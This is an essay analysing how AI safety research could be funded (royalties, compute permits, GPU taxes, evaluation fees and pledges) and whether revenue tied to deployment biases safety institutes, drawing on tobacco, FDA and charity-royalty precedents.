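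Anthropic's employees may eventually pay for more outside safety work than the Fund does. They have pledged shares to charities of their choice, and the company matches the gifts at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. According to UA.News, TechCrunch estimates these pledges at about $23 billion from employees and $53 billion from the company, and its interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety groups and to groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most good. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, WFTV reports, and gifts through intermediary funds could take longer to reach researchers.

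Royalties can also displace donations. If a safety institute starts receiving $6 million a year from a royalty, a donor who was going to give it that amount may support an animal charity instead. The institute's budget would then stay the same, even if no laboratory cut its own safety spending.

### Permits, taxes and fees

Governments can raise money from developers that refuse to sign any of these commitments, or that give their models away and have no licence revenue to earmark.

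*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits for large training runs. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for such runs and auction tradable permits within that cap. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and assign a risk multiplier. Suppose a run needs 1,000 units of computing power and a permit for one unit costs $50,000. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 needs 800 permits and pays $40 million. A developer with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 pays $75 million. For this run alone, the second developer would spend at most the $35 million difference on lowering its multiplier to 0.8.

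The scheme could therefore improve safety in two ways, by rewarding safeguards and by raising money. Christoph would spend the revenue on audits, evaluation facilities and other safety-related public goods in countries that lack them. The income might be unsteady. In the European carbon market, his model for the scheme, governments issued too many permits at first and the price crashed. A research group that relied on the auctions would have had to withstand the fall in income. Christoph also acknowledges that computing power isn't the same as harm, and that developers might split a large run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold.

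Charles Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs (the chips used to train and run AI models) to fund safety research. A 1 percent tax on $10 billion of chips would raise $100 million, whether or not the models trained on them earn anything. It would be easier to collect than a royalty on downstream sales, because the tax office would need only the invoice for the chips. But it would also fall on hospitals and weather forecasters, and on safety researchers, who need chips for their own experiments. The government could refund the tax on chips used for approved safety work, but it would then have to decide what work qualifies.

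Regulators can also charge fees for the evaluations they carry out. The fee can match the cost of each evaluation, so a regulator's income rises with the number of models it tests. The fee usually covers that testing and little else, so long-term research not tied to a particular licence application would still need another source of funding.

A law commits licence revenue to safety work more firmly than a pledge does, but the new money can still replace existing funding. If a permit auction raises $200 million for safety research, the finance ministry can cut existing grants by the same amount. Legislators can also redirect the money later.

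### How large these sums are

Even a small share of a frontier laboratory's revenue is large compared with what governments spend on testing models. According to a Bloomberg column in Mint, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has an annual budget of about £66 million (about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound), and its American counterpart gets $10 million a year.

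| Source | Amount | Compared with the British institute's annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% of sales in the invented drug deal | $6m a year | 7% |
| American counterpart's budget | $10m a year | 11% |
| 1% of Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $163m in six months | 1.8 times |
| OpenAI Foundation's planned spending, all causes | At least $1bn in 2026 | 11 times |
| 5% of Anthropic's Fund at $95 a share, if it spent that much each year | $4bn a year | 45 times |

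The last two rows cover many causes, and Anthropic hasn't promised to spend 5 percent of the Fund each year. Still, if 4 percent of that $4 billion went to safety, it would roughly match the $163 million. So it matters more whether the Fund's managers include safety among its causes than whether a licence royalty is 2 or 3 percent.

The table also shows that an ordinary licence would raise far too little to support an institution. A 0.3 percent clause would have to cover about 15 drugs as successful as the invented one to pay for the British institute. Revenue from general use of a model reaches that scale much sooner.

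More money doesn't immediately buy proportionately more safety work. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, Mint reports. If safety groups suddenly had several times as much money, they would compete for the same few specialists, and part of the increase would go into higher salaries. Higher salaries could still help if they drew people away from work on making models more capable.

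### What counts as safety work

An earmark for safety work needs a written definition of what counts, because nearly everything a laboratory does to make a model behave well also makes it easier to sell. Studying whether a model hides its intentions clearly qualifies, while teaching a customer-service model to be polite does not. Monitoring customers' use of a powerful model is harder to classify, because it may prevent serious harm but is also a cost of running the service and grows with sales. If monitoring counts, a laboratory could meet its commitment by selling more, without hiring any researchers.

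OpenAI's $1 billion cyberdefence programme is another hard case. It is offering AI tools, training and technical help to essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Helping a water company repair its systems before criminals attack them with AI reduces serious harm, which is a good reason to include the programme. But the programme teaches researchers little about how to make a model safe, and it may win OpenAI customers.

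The amount is uncertain too, because part of the help is free use of the company's own product. If serving customers costs a laboratory 15 percent of the price, as it cost Anthropic in the first half of 2026, free usage worth $100 million at list price costs about $15 million to provide. A contract should therefore count donated usage at cost or exclude it.

The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" category would define an earmark loosely. Because it includes preparation for natural epidemics, a body could spend all the earmarked money on vaccines and still comply with the earmark. Vaccines may be an excellent use of the money, but they don't reduce the risk from AI systems unless the threat they address involves AI.

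An ordinary accountant could check the revenue, the rate and the transfer to a separate account, since all three leave records. Deciding whether a project fits the definition of safety work takes technical judgement, and the candidates for that job all have weaknesses. The British institute has the expertise and no commercial interest in the result, but it relies on laboratories to grant access voluntarily and has no power to punish anyone. METR, a research organisation in California that evaluates frontier models, also has the expertise, though the columnist in Mint says there are questions about its independence. Neither could credibly audit an earmark that funded its own staff.

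Two bodies at Anthropic could do some of this work. The board has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official when the company filed to sell shares, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group of trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they are better placed than managers to question a budget cut. But the Trust's power is mainly over who sits on the board, and Anthropic doesn't expect it to intervene in day-to-day decisions. The directors of a public benefit corporation are also not directly accountable to the public, because only stockholders can sue them, and stockholders may gain when the company spends less on safety.

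An auditor would also need the laboratory's earlier budget plans, because the earmarked account would show the 100 the laboratory spent but not the cut of 60.

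## Whether funding that grows with deployment serves safety

A safety institute that receives a share of licence revenue earns more when customers use a model more. If more use brings more risk, the institute's budget for reducing risk grows with it. But the institute loses income when a laboratory delays a release, even though it may be the body best placed to recommend a delay.

### Who gains from more deployment

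Some risks grow with use. When a model gets twice as many requests, criminals have about twice as many chances to misuse it, and a rare defect has twice as many chances to appear. An institute funded by a one-time fee would have to handle the extra incidents with the same staff.

A unit royalty, unlike a profit share, can also restrain use by raising the price. In the contract-review example, a royalty of $10 per review cuts sales from 40,000 to 35,000. But the royalty doesn't target harmful use, and a fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars will probably tolerate a higher price than a school will.

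Other risks depend little on sales. A model that escapes its developer's control during testing can do harm before it has any paying customers, and so before a royalty on its sales has raised any money to prevent that harm.

One argument against royalties is that they give the recipient a financial reason to keep a model in use. The hypothetical drug licence paid an institute $6 million a year. If the laboratory withdrew the model for six months and sales stopped, the institute would lose $3 million just when it had a problem to investigate. Its staff might never consciously soften a finding, but they would know that a harsh one could cost the institute money.

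The laboratory has much stronger reasons to keep selling. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which cannot be cancelled, and argues that this creates "a powerful incentive against any pause". An earmark adds nothing to that incentive, and a laboratory that must pass 1 percent of its revenue to an outside body gains slightly less from each sale.

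When funding grows with deployment, the recipient is the main party with a new reason to want more of it, and this matters only if the recipient can affect deployment. A university group studying the inner workings of models might like higher sales but can do little to increase them. An evaluator can affect sales a lot if customers wait for its approval, and so can a government that both collects the money and writes the rules.

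### A test for the funding

Funding that grows with deployment improves safety only if

risk removed by the extra safety work > risk added by the extra deployment that the funding motive causes.

"Extra" needs a comparison, and the natural one is a fixed fee. Let *Q* be use of the model under the fee and Δ*Q* the additional use that the royalty's incentives cause. Let *h<sub>F</sub>* and *h<sub>R</sub>* be the expected harm per unit of use after the safety work that the fee and the royalty pay for. The royalty is better if

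(*h<sub>F</sub>* − *h<sub>R</sub>*) × *Q* > *h<sub>R</sub>* × Δ*Q*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Without safety funding, 100 units of use cause an expected harm of 100. A fixed fee pays for work that cuts the harm per unit by 6 percent. A royalty raises more money, which pays for work that cuts the harm per unit by 10 percent, but it also makes the institute more reluctant to recommend delays.

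| Funding | Harm per unit of use | Use | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100 | 100.0 |
| Fixed fee | 0.94 | 100 | 94.0 |
| Royalty, motive adds 2% to use | 0.90 | 102 | 91.8 |
| Royalty, motive adds 8% to use | 0.90 | 108 | 97.2 |
| Royalty, motive adds 15% to use | 0.90 | 115 | 103.5 |

The royalty leads to less expected harm than the fee as long as it adds less than about 4.4 percent to use. Above about 11.1 percent, expected harm is higher than with no funding. If the royalty also raises the price, any resulting drop in use is subtracted from Δ*Q*. If the motive added 8 percent to use and the higher price removed 5 percent, expected harm would be 92.7, and the royalty would again be safer than the fee.

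Nobody has measured these quantities for a frontier model. The closest evidence comes from a theoretical model of safety spending and from other industries that partly fund the public bodies overseeing them.

### Early money and late money

The test treats a dollar of safety work as equally useful whenever it arrives. Gan's November 2026 model shows why the timing may matter. In the model, one laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers.

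The model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At each moment the hazard, or rate of danger, is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>.

*F* is capability, and *Ḟ* is how fast it rises. The function *h* gives the danger per month of having a model that capable, and *k* gives the danger of each further step up in capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down all later danger. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves that danger. If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>.

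Half of the safety learning in the baseline needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only a fifth. A regulator caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months and allows no capability to arrive more than 12 months late. In the table, customers supply all the extra computing power for safety.

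| Share of computing power for safety research | Catastrophe if the starting risk is 75% | Catastrophe if it is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

Customers lose the same amount of service in the last two rows. Early safety work is more useful because the knowledge it produces protects against nearly all the danger still to come. It is also a smaller burden on customers, because they give up computing power when models are weaker and less computing power is available.

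Gan doesn't model royalties, but the second row works like a royalty collected in computing power at a constant rate. Each month, customers give up about 22 percent of the computing power they would have used. On that reading, the constant rate does about 7 percentage points worse than early funding when the starting risk is 75 percent, and between 2 and 3 points worse when it is 25 percent.

A royalty paid in money could lose more. Computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, so if customers keep the same share of it and prices hold steady, they make 57 percent of their payments in the last six months. A fee at signing arrives before any of those payments. In the model, learning depends on safety's share of computing power rather than the amount, so researchers learn as much from a given share in the first month as in the last, when the laboratory has eight times as many chips.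 If they learned more from a larger amount, late money would lose less.

Computing power for safety can also come from capability research, rather than only from customers. Gan's threshold for using both sources is a customer share of 63.5 percent after completion. Before completion, customers have 35.2 percent of the computing power, with safety at 14.8 percent throughout. Taking a unit from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking one from customers, but it delays completion. The two sources are equally good if completion would raise the value of customers' services by 34 percent. In the model, the value of services is the square root of their computing power, so this gain requires a customer share of 0.352 × 1.34², or about 63.5 percent.

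Customers would have 95 percent if they could use every chip freed by completion and 45 percent if they could use none, so the threshold lies between the two cases. The threshold rises to 97.4 percent if capability research starts with 65 percent of the computing power. It also rises with the size of the safety programme. Once customers may lose more than about 30 percent of their services, research should contribute whatever customers can use. A levy on customers is therefore easier to defend for a modest programme than for a very large one.

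An earmark usually fixes a share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Gan tested 13 possibilities for that productivity and found that not knowing it matters little in the ten where safety work doesn't also make models more capable. In those ten, with the 11.5 percent limit, a constant share chosen in advance leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.15 points above that of the best tested choice made with this knowledge. In the other three, the gap can reach 5.9 points even if customers can use all the freed chips.

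The 75 percent in this scenario comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The model measures computing power and an index of customer services, not money, and the laboratory's total stock of chips grows at a fixed pace, so a richer safety team couldn't buy more. It also assumes that a regulator can enforce the division and that the laboratory has no aims of its own. These assumptions remove the funding motive, so the model can inform only the left side of the inequality.

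### Selling the royalty for cash

A safety institute that needs money early can sell its future royalties to an investor. Ten annual payments of $6 million add up to $60 million, but an investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year would pay about $37 million for them today. If the royalties came from a new AI product that might be obsolete in two years, the investor might want 25 percent and pay about $21 million. The institute gets less money on average, but it can hire at once and no longer loses income if the laboratory delays a release.

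The best-known sale of this kind comes from medicine. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, gave Vertex Pharmaceuticals $150 million in total to help it develop drugs for the disease, according to Chemistry World's *‘Venture philanthropy’ model pays off with massive cash injection for charity*. In return, the foundation held royalties of between single-digit and "sub-teen" percentages of net sales, according to BioCentury's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, Royalty Pharma deal* (2014).

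In November 2014 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's affiliate sold the royalties for $3.3 billion, 22 times what the foundation had given Vertex. The buyer, Royalty Pharma (2014), called it the largest pharmaceutical royalty purchase ever completed. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2014) said it would spend the money on research, care and programmes for patients. BioCentury mentions plans for research into one-time treatments and for wider access to care.

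The sale also raised worries that ties to industry could bias the charity's mission, according to Scientific American's *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion*. The deal left some of those ties in place, although a sale for cash ought to loosen them. If annual sales of the drugs passed $5.8 billion, the charity would receive half of the royalties on the excess, according to ChemDiv's *Royalty Pharma tops its record-setting $3.3B deal with CF Foundation*. The charity kept this interest until November 2020, when Royalty Pharma agreed to buy it for $575 million at once and possibly $75 million later (Royalty Pharma, 2020).

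The charity still had a stake in Vertex's sales for six years after it appeared to have sold its interest. A safety institute that wanted to end its financial interest in a model would have to sell its entire stake. Even then, it would have a reason to praise the model before the sale, because the price depends on how much the buyer expects customers to use the model.

The comparison makes royalties look better than it should, for two reasons. First, the drugs treat the charity's own patients, so higher sales mostly serve its purpose, whereas an AI safety institute may sometimes have to argue for lower sales. Second, the case is famous because it succeeded, and charities that backed failed drugs had no royalties to sell.

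### Governments that live on tobacco money

In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement was supposed to cover the medical costs of smoking and support tobacco control, but it did not require the states to spend the money that way. Because the payments depend partly on cigarette sales, the states gained a financial interest in sales they were trying to reduce.

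*Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* (Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues, 2014) tested whether states that received more settlement money did more against smoking. It compared each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia with itself over time, using 204 observations from 1999, 2002, 2004 and 2006. It measured their efforts with an index of resources, capacity and activities. An extra dollar of settlement money per resident was associated with a fall of 0.316 in the index.

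The direction of this result is more believable than its size. By this estimate, $3 per resident would move an average state's index by a full standard deviation (0.91). In the District of Columbia, one of the study's examples, payments rose by $7 per resident while the index fell by 0.44, or about 0.06 per dollar.

The cause is uncertain too. Jayawardhana and colleagues suggest that states may have limited tobacco control to protect their income, but they also point out that stronger tobacco control reduces smoking and therefore payments. That would produce the same negative association even if no official was trying to protect the payments. The fall appeared only in the resources part of the index, which counts money and staff, not in capacity or activities. This fits legislators diverting the funds better than it fits a deliberate effort to protect cigarette sales.

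States diverted tobacco money to other uses on a large scale. In 2015 they took in over $25 billion from the tobacco settlement and tobacco taxes, and planned to spend $490.4 million, or 1.9 percent, on comprehensive tobacco control, according to *State-Specific Prevalence of Current Cigarette Smoking and Smokeless Tobacco Use Among Adults*. That was less than 15 percent of what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended.

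Many states had sold bonds backed by their future payments, which allows a rough test of the cash remedy. Jayawardhana and colleagues found no difference in tobacco control between those states and the rest. With so few observations, they could have missed a real difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that selling the stream is enough. A legislature can spend a lump sum on roads as easily as an annual payment.

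Money that did reach tobacco control seems to have worked. Tauras, Xu and colleagues (2018) found in *State tobacco control expenditures and tax paid cigarette sales* that higher state spending on tobacco control was associated with lower cigarette sales between 2008 and 2012 in every version of their analysis. The settlement also provided the initial funding for truth, a national campaign against youth smoking. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* concludes that the campaign's return was comparable to that of other prevention campaigns. An AI safety fund would probably do better to copy the campaign's funding than the payments to states, since legislatures have many other uses for the money.

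### Drug companies that pay their regulator

Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether their drugs may be sold. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, reports that the application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016. Companies also pay a smaller annual fee for each approved product, so part of the agency's income grows with approvals, though not with sales. The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the law, and the share of drugs approved rose from 60 percent in the early 1990s to 80 percent by 2000.

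Faster approval can save lives, so these figures alone don't show that the fees corrupted anyone. But the FDA had accepted deadlines in exchange for the fees, and in March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, at first putting the rate at 14 percent for those drugs and 3 percent for others. After the FDA objected, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five serious warnings and said that the agency had missed many itself. The revised study raised the rate for the 226 other drugs to 5 percent and still found a link between deadlines and safety problems, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

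A later, larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), confirmed that approvals pile up before deadlines, but *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) disputes its conclusions about safety. The drugs that reviewers finish at the last minute may also be harder cases, which would make deadlines look more harmful than they are.

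Carpenter objected to the deadlines, not the fees. He told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that he wasn't arguing for abandoning deadlines, but that other mechanisms might balance speed and rigour better. Psychiatric Times quotes his team as proposing "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". A laboratory could attach a similar condition to safety money, for example by paying evaluators only if they report within two weeks. That could do more harm than the royalty rate. The comparison is limited, because the FDA can legally refuse a product, while an AI evaluator usually depends on the laboratory for access.

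### Limiting the recipient's stake

A minimum payment and a cap reduce what a recipient can gain or lose from a release decision. The next table again uses the example of the institute that expects $6 million a year.

| Terms | Release on time | Six months late | Sales double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain royalty | $6m | $3m | $12m |
| Royalty with a $5m minimum and a $7m cap | $6m | $5m | $7m |
| Fixed annual payment | $6m | $6m | $6m |

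With the minimum and the cap, recommending a six-month delay costs the institute $1 million instead of $3 million. The minimum has to remain payable when the laboratory holds a model back for safety reasons, because that is when the institute most needs the protection.

A reserve helps if the laboratory can't pay. An institute that saved a tenth of its income would need ten years to put aside one year's budget, which is far too slow for this industry. A two-part contract could fill the reserve at signing, and the upfront payment would also fund the early research that Gan's model favours.

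Several laboratories could also pay into a common pool run by people none of them appoints. If three laboratories each paid $2 million a year, a six-month delay at one of them would cost the institute $1 million, even without a minimum payment.

The narrower these safeguards make the band between the minimum and the cap, the less the safety budget grows as use and risk grow. One solution is to keep the cap on evaluators' funding and send everything above it to researchers who have no say over releases. Total funding would still rise with deployment, but the people who advise on whether to delay a release would lose little by recommending a delay.

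The laboratory would still have its own reasons to keep selling. The article in Common Dreams proposes a federal licence with an enforceable power to pause training or deployment, which no computing contract could override. That power would restrain the laboratory directly, however the safety work was funded.
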